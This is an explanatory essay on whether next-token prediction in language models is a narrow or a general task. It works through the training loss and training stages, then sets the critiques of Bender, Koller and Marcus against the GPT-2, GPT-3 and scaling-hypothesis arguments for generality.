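# Is next-token prediction a narrow task or a general one?

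## What next-token prediction is, and what "narrow" and "general" mean

A large language model is a computer program that reads and writes text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. In the first stage of training, a model repeats one exercise trillions of times. It is given the beginning of a text and estimates what comes next. Some people think a program built this way is narrow, a very good autocomplete. Others reply that predicting human writing well takes many different abilities, so the exercise is broader than it looks. Still others think the exercise doesn't determine what kind of system results. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing what the exercise is, how much of a current model's training it covers, and what "narrow" and "general" mean.

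### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

A token is a short piece of text. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, it can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and in English it averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Spaces and capitals matter, so "red", "Red" and "red" with a space before it can be three different tokens. Common words tend to be single tokens, while rarer ones are split into several. *The difference between tokens and words* (2025) reports that in one English word list, 6,015 words took one token each, 37,012 took two and 26,283 took three. The longest, "netzahualcoyotl", took eight. For the examples below, treating a token as a word is accurate enough.

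Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one. After "The cat sat on the", a good model might give 0.3 to "mat", 0.1 to "floor", 0.05 to "sofa" and almost nothing to "therefore". The model computes these probabilities using billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random and are set by training. The essay *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* illustrates training with the sentence "The cat sat on the mat". The training software splits the sentence into pairs, each made up of a beginning and the token that followed it, such as "The" and "cat", then "The cat" and "sat". Because the text supplies the correct next token, nobody has to label the data by hand. For each pair, the software changes the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable and the others less probable.

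The model predicts one token at a time, but the text it predicts from can be very long, often tens of thousands of tokens and sometimes a million. The computation at each position also feeds into the predictions at later positions, so training adjusts that computation to improve those predictions as well as the prediction of the next token.

To write a text, software outside the model draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. If the software draws "sofa" after "The cat sat on the", the model's next probabilities are for a text about a cat on a sofa. This repeats until the software draws a special token that marks the end. At step ten of a chatbot's reply, therefore, steps one to nine are already fixed and nothing after step ten exists yet (Amo Alonso and Pavone, *Controllable AI*, 2026).

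### The loss, worked through

Training needs a number for how good the predictions are. That number is the loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. For a text of T tokens it is

loss = −(1/T) × [ln p(token 1) + ln p(token 2) + … + ln p(token T)]

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came, given all the tokens before it. Lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The table below uses the same sentence with invented probabilities for two models. They agree on the first three words. After "I really like", the cautious model gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.04, while the overconfident one puts 0.98 on "coffee" and leaves "chocolate" one chance in ten thousand.

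| Token that came | Cautious model: p | −ln p | Overconfident model: p | −ln p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | 0.10 | 2.303 | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| really | 0.05 | 2.996 | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| like | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| chocolate | 0.04 | 3.219 | 0.0001 | 9.210 |
| Loss (average) | | 2.303 | | 3.800 |

One bad guess raises the loss by 65%. The 0.98 on "coffee" raises it only by leaving less probability for "chocolate". A model that spread its probability evenly over ten thousand tokens would have the same loss at that position.

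If the cautious model had been certain of "chocolate", its loss would have dropped only to 1.498, because the loss on a token cannot be below zero. That loss has no upper limit, however, so over many texts a model gets the lowest average loss by giving each continuation the probability with which it really occurs. If people who write "I really like" go on to "chocolate" 4% of the time, the best probability to give it is 0.04, and even a perfect predictor has a loss above zero.

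The loss is also often reported as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. The cautious model has a perplexity of 10, so it was on average as uncertain as someone choasing among ten equally likely tokens. The overconfident model has a perplexity of about 45. The loss also measures compression. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) shows that the loss summed over the tokens of a text, with logarithms to base 2, is the number of bits needed to store that text, provided the decoder has the same model. "I really like chocolate" takes about 13 bits with the cautious model and 22 with the overconfident one. This is why Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, can describe pretraining in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor.

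Greene also tried it on real text, a megabyte of news articles from 2026, published after the models he used. The ordinary compression program gzip needed 3.03 bits for each byte of text, and a language model with 14 billion weights needed 0.60. (That figure leaves out the size of the model itself, which for so small a file dwarfs the saving.)

### How developers train a model in 2026

According to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), next-token prediction was the main way developers trained language models between 2018 and 2023, and much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from doing about a million times more of it. The models people use today go through further stages of training.

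Pretraining still comes first. It produces a base model, which continues documents. If given a question, a base model may answer it or may continue with more questions, as if the text were an exam paper.

Many developers then add a stage called midtraining, which normally keeps the same loss but changes the text. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), they do this because pretraining usually runs on short stretches of text and includes almost no records of AI agents at work. Agents are models that carry out tasks over many steps with software tools. In one of the paper's experiments, a model was tested on SWE-bench Verified, which measures how well models fix bugs in real software. After identical later training, it scored 64.5 with 500 billion tokens of midtraining and 60.7 without them.

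The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects instructions paired with good responses and trains the model to imitate the responses. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives nearly the same formula for pretraining and fine-tuning. Pretraining maximises the log-probability of each token given the tokens before it, which is the same as minimising the loss above. Fine-tuning does this for the tokens of the response, given the instruction. So "it predicts the next token" accurately describes the training in every stage so far, because the weights change to make an existing text more probable.

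In reinforcement learning, the model writes a whole attempt of its own, with no existing document to supply the correct next tokens. A program or a second model scores the attempt, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring attempts more probable. Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 24 and the model makes eight attempts, three of which end in the right answer, 408. If correct attempts score 1 and wrong ones score 0, the average is 0.375. In GRPO, a widely used method, the training software compares each attempt's score with that average. It then pushes up the probability of every token in the correct attempts in proportion to 0.625, and pushes down the probability of every token in the wrong ones in proportion to 0.375 (before some rescaling). Even an odd step in the working is pushed up if the attempt ends in the right answer.

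The score can come from an automatic check, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a final training stage that used only RLVR, because a program could check the answer to every prompt. The developers therefore did not need a reward model, a separate network that grades answers and whose errors might have outweighed the useful signal. Where no such check exists, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model trained on people's preferences grades the answers. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, includes such a stage to improve the quality of open-ended answers. Its developers excluded prompts with complicated instructions from that stage because the reward model could not reliably judge whether an answer met all the conditions.

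McGoldrick (2026), in *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, distinguishes pretraining from RLVR by why a token becomes more likely. In pretraining, it becomes more likely because it appeared in the data, while in RLVR it does so because the sequence containing it earned a high reward. He illustrates this with two chess programs. One has learned from a database of grandmaster games and outputs the move a grandmaster would probably make. The other, an idealised engine, has explored every possible game and outputs the move most likely to win. Both produce one move at a time, but McGoldrick thinks it would be strange to call the second program a next-move predictor.

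After a model has gone through reinforcement learning, "predicts the next token" describes its output format. The model still computes probabilities over its vocabulary, and software still draws one token at a time. This includes the reasoning tokens that, according to OpenAI, some models produce before the visible answer and users pay for without seeing. The next-token loss belongs to the earlier stage, pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss measures the raw pretrained model and does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. How much ability reinforcement learning adds is a separate and disputed question.

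The last ingredient is software around the model, often called a harness, and it involves no training. The harness passes the model documents, runs the code it writes and returns the results as more tokens. Amo Alonso and Pavone use the example of booking a flight. The model outputs a question about whether the customer prefers morning or afternoon, the customer's reply becomes part of the next input, and the exchange continues. According to Raschka, pretraining supplies knowledge, later training makes it accessible, and the harness applies it.

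### Narrow and general

A chess engine is a clear example of a narrow system. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had two main parts: a search function that looked ahead through possible moves, and an evaluation function that scored how good each resulting position was (Plaat, *Learning to Play*, 2026). It could outplay anyone alive at chess but could not play draughts.

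In the ordinary sense, narrow means competent in one kind of task, and general means competent across many kinds, including unfamiliar ones. People are general in this sense. Someone who plays chess badly can also follow a recipe, fill in a tax form, calm down an angry neighbour and pick up an unfamiliar card game in an evening. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes people as the only existing example of general intelligence and sets the bar for an artificial one at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Versatility and proficiency are separate qualities, since Deep Blue was highly proficient at chess but had no versatility.

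Some cases fall between narrow and general, and some researchers want a scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reviews both a scheme that sorts systems into narrow and general and a proposal by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel for five degrees of generality. At the fourth degree, a system can handle most of the domains in which people do mental work, and at the fifth, it can handle all of them.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that even human intelligence is specialised, and that people overlook this because they measure by human standards. On this view, Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other people, who are bad at it. This is a fair point, and it makes "general" a relative term, but Deep Blue's human opponent could still do a much wider range of tasks than Deep Blue could.

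*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) proposes a more radical definition of narrowness, based on who adapts the system. A system is narrow if a person has to rewrite the prompt or retrain the model for each new setting, however many tasks it can do. Most pretrained models are narrow by this definition. But the definition measures independence from human help, and a system that depends heavily on such help could still do a very wide range of work.

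### What might be general about a language model

Deep Blue is narrow because its builders designed it to win chess games, it did nothing else, and its inner workings dealt only with chess. A language model is harder to classify, partly because people who call one narrow or general may be talking about different aspects of it.

"Next-token prediction" may mean the training objective, the quantity that training adjusts the model to improve. In pretraining this is the loss, which is calculated the same way for every text. The objective looks narrow because it scores only one kind of output, a probability for the next token, but it also looks general because the text can be a recipe, a proof or a quarrel, and the loss depends on how well the model predicts each of them.

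They may instead mean how the finished system behaves when someone gives it work. The evidence here is performance on many kinds of task, especially tasks unlike those in the training. A deployed model's behaviour depends on every stage of its training and on the harness, so crediting it to pretraining requires further argument.

Or they may mean the internal mechanisms, the computations that turn an input into probabilities. For example, two networks might give identical outputs for sums that often appear in their training text, even though one has stored the answers and the other carries out a procedure that works for any two numbers.

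A system can be broad in one of these respects and narrow in another. A phone with a chess program, a translator and a calculator covers many tasks, although each program does only its own. A pocket calculator uses one method of addition to add numbers that nobody has added before, but it can only do arithmetic. Philosophers also disagree about which aspect makes a system the kind of thing it is.

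Pretraining scores a language model only on the probability it assigns to the next token, yet developers build systems from these models that write programs, translate and prove theorems. If these systems are general, does the generality lie in the training objective, the systems' behaviour, or their internal mechanisms?

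## The view that a text predictor is narrow by construction

People who call language models narrow usually argue from the training objective. They say a system that learned only to continue text has learned only about text, whatever else it appears to do. The best-known academic version of this argument comes from the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. They were writing about meaning, when GPT-2 was in the news, and hardly mentioned narrowness, so readers have to infer what their argument implies about it.

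### Form, meaning and an octopus

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) uses "language model" for any system trained only to predict strings of text. It defines form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth, and meaning as the relation between a form and something outside language. It represents meaning as a set M of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that someone can use e to evoke. It defines understanding an expression as getting from e to i.

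Speakers of a language share a conventional meaning for each expression, which stays constant from one use to the next. A listener starts from that meaning and works out what the speaker intends from the situation and from guesses about the speaker. When a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", for example, the listener has to work out that the photographer wants a hand inside the coat, and a dictionary won't help much. Bender and Koller claim that text alone carries too little information for a learner to recover either the conventional meanings or the intents, because it contains only the expressions.

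They illustrate this with a story. A and B, two English speakers, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph through an underwater cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see the islands, but is very good at statistics and eventually learns to predict B's replies accurately. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

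At first this works, because much of what A and B send each other is evening chat, and O only needs to reply coherently. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building it and asks how it went. O has no idea what coconuts or ropes are, but those words appear in similar contexts to "mango" and "nail", and B used to answer messages about such things with praise, so O sends "Cool idea, great job!" A may well be satisfied, but only because A reads meaning into the reply. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks. Bender and Koller think O must fail here, because the task requires an accurate mapping between words and things.

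They tried a version of the bear scene on GPT-2, and none of its five completions would have helped. The advice in one was to punch the bear and run to the store, and in another to strap the sticks to one's chest.

But O has less to do in this scene than the story suggests. A can see the sticks, so O only has to send back words that A can use, not pick a stick out of a row of objects. An octopus that could never recognise a coconut might still have learned from enough messages that ropes snap under load and that a long, sharp stick keeps an animal at a distance. Whether text contains enough information for that is a separate question. Bender and Koller argue that people keep forming new intents about a changing world, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply. That follows only if O learns by storing pairs, rather than by learning a general procedure, as a child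 does with long addition.

Two smaller thought experiments show what is missing from the training data. In one, a model learns from all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no sample inputs or outputs, and then has to run a program. In the other, it learns from English text and unlabelled photographs, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller call both tests ridiculous to make the point that nothing in the training connects the code or text to its meaning. Colleagues objected that real code includes unit tests, which give the expected output for a given input. Bender and Koller concede that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

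That concession matters because ordinary text also contains worked sums, questions with answers and instructions with their results. They also exempt systems trained on further data that spell out how texts relate in meaning. Their argument therefore covers base models but not models that have gone through reinforcement learning, which are no longer "language models" in their sense.

### What "stochastic parrot" meant

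The phrase comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper that Bender wrote the next year with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and others. "Stochastic" means random according to probabilities. The paper uses "stochastic parrot" to describe a system that haphazardly joins bits of language from its training data, using information about how they tend to combine but not about what they mean.

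This is a claim about competence, and the paper makes a few more. It argues that language models succeed only at tasks that can be solved by manipulating form, that they produce text without communicative intent or a model of the world or the reader, and that their high scores on tests of understanding come from accidental cues in the test items. There was evidence for the last claim. BERT, a Google model from 2018, did surprisingly well on a test of argument comprehension, but its score fell to chance when researchers added altered items that cancelled out the words that gave away the answers. The result is convincing for BERT on that test, but researchers have to check how far it extends to each later model.

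Most of the paper concerns data, carbon emissions and harm. One training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. Text from the internet overrepresents some groups and their prejudices, and developers collect more of it than they can document. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after machine translation turned his "good morning" into "attack them". Models can leak personal information from their training text. A system that understood every word it read could have all of these problems, and a model trained with low emissions on carefully chosen text could still be a parrot. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, similarly argues that the phrase "stochastic parrot" began as shorthand for the whole critique and turned into a general theory of what the models are.

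Bender and colleagues report that the range of tasks language models can do has grown. Early models mostly helped speech recognisers and translation programs choose among candidate outputs. Later ones could summarise, answer questions and do other tasks that seem to involve meaning, with little or no retraining.

### Autocomplete

A phone keyboard that suggests the next word does the same task as a language model in pretraining, which is why critics call the models "glorified autocomplete". The essay *They Are Brilliant Plagiarists* traces ChatGPT's method to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who used it one letter at a time.

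Language models and older text predictors perform the same task, which invites people to assume that their abilities are similar. But a shared task is poor evidence of similar ability. Deep Blue and a beginner both play chess, at very different levels. The older programs that Bender and colleagues describe predicted each word from the few before it, usually five or fewer, and a big table of counts is enough for that. No table could list the continuations of thousand-word texts, because almost every such text is new. A program that predicts well from a thousand words must therefore be doing something besides looking up the answer, though comparing it to older programs doesn't show what.

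### Marcus and the missing world model

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, reaches a similar conclusion in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (The Gradient, 2020) by giving GPT-2 descriptions of simple situations to complete. GPT-2 answered that two trophies on a table plus one more made five trophies, and that four plates with one cookie each held 24 cookies. It completed a sentence about someone who grew up in Athens with fluent Greek, but gave fluent English for someone from Hamburg and Creole for someone from Mykonos. It usually supplied the right kind of word, a number or a language, but often the wrong number or language. On a pilot benchmark, it got about 20.6% right.

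Marcus concluded that prediction is only one component of understanding. People understand many sentences they could never have predicted. Shakespeare's audience may not have expected him to compare someone to a summer's day, but they understood the comparison.

Marcus calls it absurd to blame the lack of pictures, since a reader can imagine what happened from the six-word story about baby shoes for sale, never worn. So he thinks text can be enough for a mind with the right equipment, while Bender and Koller think text alone is too little for any learner. Training a model on captioned photographs would partly address their objection but not his.

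The equipment Marcus has in mind is a world model, which he defines in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (2025) as a persistent, stable and updatable internal representation of some set of things in some part of the world. An ordinary chess program has a world model because it records which piece is on which square and updates that record after each move. Nobody can identify such a record inside a language model, and Marcus argues that training doesn't produce a working substitute.

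Chess is his main test case. The standard openings appear so often in the training text that a model can produce them from statistics alone. By the middle of a game, there are billions of possible positions, so past games are little help and models start to make illegal moves. ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen cannot jump over a knight, then made that move in a game. Mathieu Acher, a computer scientist, got OpenAI's o3 to make illegal moves after four moves in one game and six in another.

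These games show that the models of the time tracked the board poorly, but the models may still have had some representation of it. A beginner who overlooks a pin also makes illegal moves, yet has some picture of the position. Scott Alexander makes a related reply in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*. He thinks people don't have tidy world models either, only messy habits of thought that come close to one when they work well. Marcus allows one exception, a network trained on the board game Othello. Researchers have since done a good deal of work looking inside the networks, which is a more direct test than counting illegal moves.

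### The view in 2025 and 2026

In *The AI Con* (2025), a book for general readers, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines". *Beyond the Hype*, Next Big Idea Club's summary of the book, explains why such a machine would look general. People use language in nearly everything they do, so a program that imitates language can seem close to diagnosing illnesses and tutoring children. On this account, one skill, imitation, appears in many settings.

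Bender's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) addresses breadth most directly. She accepts that one kind of algorithm can learn from many kinds of data, but adds that any system trained on a specific task is specialised for that task. She describes programs that fold proteins, play chess, translate or hold conversations as separate and purpose-built, and says the label "AI" makes them look like a single flexible thing. Her description is true of a protein-folding program but fits chatbots less well, because the same chatbot can translate a letter, discuss it and then play chess, even if badly. Bender explains good test results by saying that the system models the distribution of words while the testers read reasoning into its output.

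Marcus has focused on reliability. According to The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025), he considers generative AI too flawed to be transformative.

### From one objective to narrowness

None of these writers sets out the case for narrowness in steps. Assembled from what they do say, it runs roughly like this:

1. In pretraining, a language model has one objective, next-token prediction.
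2. The only evidence it learns from is text, which is form without meaning.
3. Training on this objective and this evidence can produce only knowledge of which forms tend to go together.
4. General competence takes more than knowledge of which forms go together.
5. Therefore a pretrained language model is narrow.

The conclusion doesn't follow without the premise about what training can produce. An objective determines how a system is scored, but not what the system will come to contain as its score improves. The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* describes a network that the OpenAI researcher Alec Radford trained in 2017 to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. He found that it had also become a state-of-the-art detector of whether a review was positive or negative. It was never scored on this, but knowing the reviewer's mood helped it predict the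 next character. Although this is a long way from general competence, it shows that a system trained on one task isn't necessarily limited to that task.

The writers defend the missing premise in different ways. Bender and Koller argue that the information isn't in the text. Marcus infers the premise from the models' mistakes and their lack of explicit data structures. Bender comes close to assuming it when she remarks that a system is specialised for the task it was trained on.

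The phrase "knowledge of which forms go together" is also ambiguous. It could mean something like the keyboard's table of counts. Broad competence then plausibly takes more, but the claim that training can produce nothing else becomes a factual claim about neural networks, and may be false. Or the phrase could mean everything that helps to predict text. Training then obviously produces nothing else, but this knowledge might include arithmetic, which helps to predict what comes after "17 × 24 =". The argument works only if the phrase means the same thing in both premises, and I know of no reading on which both are obvious.

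### Understanding, reliability and breadth

Critics often move between saying that language models don't understand, that they're unreliable and that they aren't general, but each of these claims could be true without the others. A pocket calculator is reliable without understanding anything, and a tired interpreter understands both languages but still makes mistakes. The octopus could converse on any number of subjects before the bear arrived and, if Bender and Koller are right, understood nothing.

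Marcus's trophies and illegal chess moves are mainly evidence about reliability, as is Yann LeCun's argument that small errors accumulate as a model writes. Neither shows that a system handles few kinds of task, and Marcus called GPT-2 "essentially boundless in what it can talk about" in the same article that listed its failures. Talking about a subject is easier than being competent in it, and a system that is unreliable enough at a task can't do that task. Reliability therefore limits breadth, but it has to be measured task by task.

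In *Language and Thought* (2024), the philosopher Daniel Rothschild defends the view that language models reason broadly. He counts reasoning as domain-general if it works across many of the subjects that people reason about, such as number, location and other people's goals, and can combine them in one inference. He asked ChatGPT, for example, what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short. He considers language models the only AI systems that do well across the full range of such questions, and he doesn't think copying can explain it, because there isn't enough text in the world to contain every such question and its answer. He also grants that the models of 2024 were weak at careful logic and long arguments, and someone could accept his view while denying that the models understand anything.

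### Can meaning lie in the relations among words?

The most direct philosophical reply to the octopus argument denies that meaning depends on contact with things. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) point out that there is no object we can point at for "justice", and that people can think about an aphid-sized accordion although none exists. Even "postage stamp" is hard to tie to a kind of object, because a stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house or exist only online. It is a stamp because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter to get the letter delivered. On this view, called conceptual role theory, a concept gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts, in this case payment, letters and delivery.

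Text contains a lot of information about such relations, because people with those concepts wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill compare inferring the relations from text to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They also cite a finding that in a model trained only on text, the internal representations of colour words were related to each other in roughly the way the colours are. They say the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, such as what one looks like, but has other parts. If they are right, finding out what a model means by its words requires examining how its internal states relate to each other, because its objective, data and architecture are not enough to tell.

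Bender and Koller had anticipated something like this. They accept that networks capture similarity of meaning, but call it a weak reflection of actual meaning, since relations among forms, however rich, stay within language. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) similarly argues that replacing the world with people's concepts of it weakens the link between words and things without explaining how a model's words are linked to anything at all. Even a theory that puts meaning in the inferences people draw needs points where language connects to the world, as when someone sees an animal and says "this is a cat", or hears the sentence and acts on it.

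The tie may instead come through other people. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an argument by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen that models may inherit reference from the community whose text they learn from, much as people can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him. It also cites a 2022 poll in which about half of the language-processing researchers asked thought that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

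This dispute matters less to the question of narrowness than either side's tone suggests. Even if Piantadosi and Hill are right, a model could have real concepts for only a few subjects. It could also lack meaning, if Bender and Koller are right about reference, and still give useful answers on thousands of subjects. A model would be narrow if it couldn't work out useful answers from relations among words, and people can test whether it can.

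### What the view predicts

Part of the view can't be tested. Bender and Koller discuss translation systems that learn from separate texts in two languages rather than from paired translations. They write that if these systems became as accurate as those trained on pairs, that would either seem to contradict their conclusion or show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. A defender can therefore always reply that the task never needed understanding. Pinker takes a similar position on GPT-3's successors in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*. He doubted that they would stop blundering, and added that even success wouldn't show they were approaching general intelligence.

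Other parts of this view have testable consequences. Bender and Koller hold that the amount of text makes no difference, so a bigger model with the same objective should go on failing wherever meaning matters. Their example was "Three plus five equals", which GPT-2 completed with seven, six, ten and five, and once with no number at all. They wrongly judged the sum to be beyond any pure language model. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020 with the same objective and over a hundred times as many weights, could add two-digit numbers almost without error after seeing a few examples. It also handled the situations where Marcus had shown GPT-2 failing. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Davis (2020) responded with new failures. Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* describes the resulting cycle, in which critics name a task that they say needs real intelligence, a larger model does it, and the critics find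 a harder one. This cycle is a good reason to doubt that any single failure shows a permanent limit. It doesn't refute Marcus's claim that something is missing underneath, because testing that claim needs a different kind of test.

Marcus also forecast, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM, 2025), that systems unable to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with eight discs were not going to "solve physics". He told Hoffmann, in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, that language models had reached a point of diminishing returns. The systems that now prove theorems are strong evidence against diminishing returns. They are weaker evidence against the claim about prediction alone, because they also rely on reinforcement learning and the software around the model.

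Cleaner tests would use base models and control their training data. Researchers could train one on programs with every input, output and unit test removed, then check whether it tracks what the programs do. In chess, if Marcus is right, the share of illegal moves should rise steeply as positions become less like those in recorded games, and the network should contain no stable record of the board. More generally, a base model should quickly get worse at tasks as they become less like its training text.

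## The view that predicting human text contains many tasks

The case for narrowness assumes that training on text can teach a model only which forms go together. People who consider the task general accept that pretraining teaches a model only what helps it predict text, but they think this includes a great deal. Human text records people adding up bills, translating letters, explaining jokes and arguing about physics. To predict all of this well, a model would have to do at least some of what those people did. On this view, next-token prediction is a meta-task, one that can't be done well without doing many others.

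### Tasks written in words

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the 2019 paper that introduced GPT-2, gives an early mathematical version of the argument. Radford, Wu and colleagues described the AI systems of the time as narrow experts, and suspected this was because each was trained for a single task on a single kind of data. Training on many tasks at once looked like a remedy, but it might take hundreds or thousands of combinations of dataset and objective, far more than researchers could easily build by hand. The two most ambitious attempts had used only 10 and 17.

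A system that does one task estimates p(output | input), the probability of an output given an input. A translation program, for instance, estimates how probable each French sentence is given an English one. A general system has to do different things with the same sentence, such as translate it, summarise it or say whether it's rude, so it needs to estimate p(output | input, task). Engineers often built the task into the network's architecture or the training procedure. Radford and colleagues pointed out that words can specify it too. A translation example then becomes one sequence containing the instruction "translate to french", the English text and the French text. All three parts are tokens, so p(output | input, task) is the probability of some tokens given the tokens before them, which a language model already computes.

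Before averaging, the loss on such a sequence has three parts:

total loss = loss on the instruction + loss on the input + loss on the output

Supervised training for translation counts only the last part, while next-token training counts all three. Radford and colleagues therefore describe the supervised objective as the unsupervised one "only evaluated on a subset of the sequence", and conclude that the global minimum of the unsupervised objective is also a global minimum of the supervised one. This is because a model that gave every token its true probability would make each part as small as it can be. A perfect predictor of texts containing translations would therefore also predict the translations perfectly, whether they were good or bad.

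The parts do compete if the model is too small to get everything right. Such a model may reach a lower total loss by improving on the English and neglecting the French. Radford and colleagues called the setting "slightly toy" and thought the practical problem was whether training could reach the minimum. In their preliminary experiments, large enough models learned several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with supervised training.

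Web pages contain demonstrations of tasks, though they rarely label them. The training text for GPT-2 came from 8 million documents that Reddit users had linked to and other users had rated well. In one of them, a man who hates the word "perfume" says that it's somewhat better in French: "parfum". A model that knows some French has a better chance of predicting "parfum". Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough model would learn to infer and perform the tasks demonstrated in its training text because doing so would improve its predictions.

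They tested this by giving GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion weights, a variety of tasks as texts to continue, with no further training. On CoQA, a test in which the model answers a series of questions about a passage, it scored 55 on F1, which measures how well an answer's words match a reference answer. This equalled or beat three of four baseline systems, which had learned from more than 127,000 question-and-answer pairs that GPT-2 did not use. People scored 89. Overlap between the test passages and the training text accounted for at most about one point of GPT-2's score.

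To get summaries from GPT-2, researchers added "TL;DR:" after a news article. This stands for "too long; didn't read", and people online often put it before a summary. On a measure of word overlap with reference summaries, GPT-2 scored 21.40 with this prompt and 15.03 without it, so the prompt clearly changed what it did. But three sentences picked at random from the article scored 20.98, and GPT-2 got details wrong, such as how many cars had crashed.

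GPT-2 also translated French into English, scoring 11.5 against 33.5 for the best system that had learned without paired translations. Radford and colleagues did not expect even that score, because they had deliberately removed pages in other languages, leaving only about 10 megabytes of French. They judged GPT-2's performance without task-specific training to be "far from use-able", and noticed that it often answered a "who" question with any name from the passage. GPT-2 had begun to learn several tasks that nobody had trained it for, but it wasn't very good at them.

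### Learning a task from the prompt

GPT-3 had the same objective and 175 billion weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, reported that it scored 81.5 on CoQA with no worked examples in the prompt and 85.0 with several. They mainly studied this use of examples, which they called in-context learning. The prompt typically contains 10 to 100 examples of a task, and the model continues with the next case without any change to its weights. For example, if a prompt reads "gaot = goat, brid = bird, hosre =", a model that has learned the pattern will give "horse" a high probability.

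"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" included some tasks that the training text was unlikely to contain directly. GPT-3 could unscramble words, do three-digit arithmetic and use an unfamiliar word in a sentence after seeing it defined once, though not always reliably. Larger models often benefited more from examples in the prompt. GPT-3 still struggled with some reading comprehension tests and with judging whether one statement follows from another.

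Nobody designed GPT-3 to learn from examples, but it's easy to see how prediction could lead there. Many documents repeat a small task, as a page of spelling corrections or a list of countries and capitals does. A model that works out from the first few entries what the list is about will predict the rest of it better. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, give a mathematical account of this. They suppose that each document has a hidden "concept" that runs through it, which the model has to infer from the text so far:

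p(next token | prompt) = sum over all concepts of p(next token | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

Each example in the prompt makes some concepts less probable, so the prediction comes to depend on the concepts that fit the examples. Xie and colleagues built a small artificial dataset with this kind of long-range coherence, and two quite different types of network learned in context after training on it. Larger models were better at learning in context, even when their pretraining loss was the same as that of smaller models.

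On this view, the model picks out a task that its training covered. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the prompt or recognised ones from its training. A system that recognised thousands of tasks from a few examples could do a wide range of things. But general competence also includes unfamiliar tasks, and a system that can only recognise tasks from its training may fail at those.

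### What is left to learn as the loss falls

The essayist Gwern Branwen drew the boldest conclusion from GPT-3. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) defends the idea that intelligence is mostly simple networks and learning algorithms applied to varied experience on a large enough scale. For text, this relies on what Gwern calls the pretraining thesis. As a model's loss falls, it runs out of easy things to learn, and any further improvement has to come from harder ones. The essay gives rough figures for this progression, in bits per character (the loss with logarithms to base 2, counted per character instead of per token):

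| Bits per character | What the model has learned by then |
| --- | --- |
| 8 | Nothing; every character is equally likely |
| About 5 | Which letters are common and how often spaces come |
| 3 to 4 | Which words exist, and punctuation |
| Below 3 | Which words tend to occur together |
| About 2 | Enough word order for sentences to start making sense |
| 1 to 2 | Enough to sound human for a few sentences |

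After that, the remaining mistakes are obvious to a reader but hardly affect the loss. Gwern's example is "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that doesn't connect names with pronouns might give "she" and "he" equal probability, which adds one bit to the loss, or about 0.014 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters. Forgetting that someone in the story died ten sentences ago adds even less, because it rarely matters. Gwern concludes that the last bits are the "deepest", since what remains to be predicted depends on causes, motives and logic.

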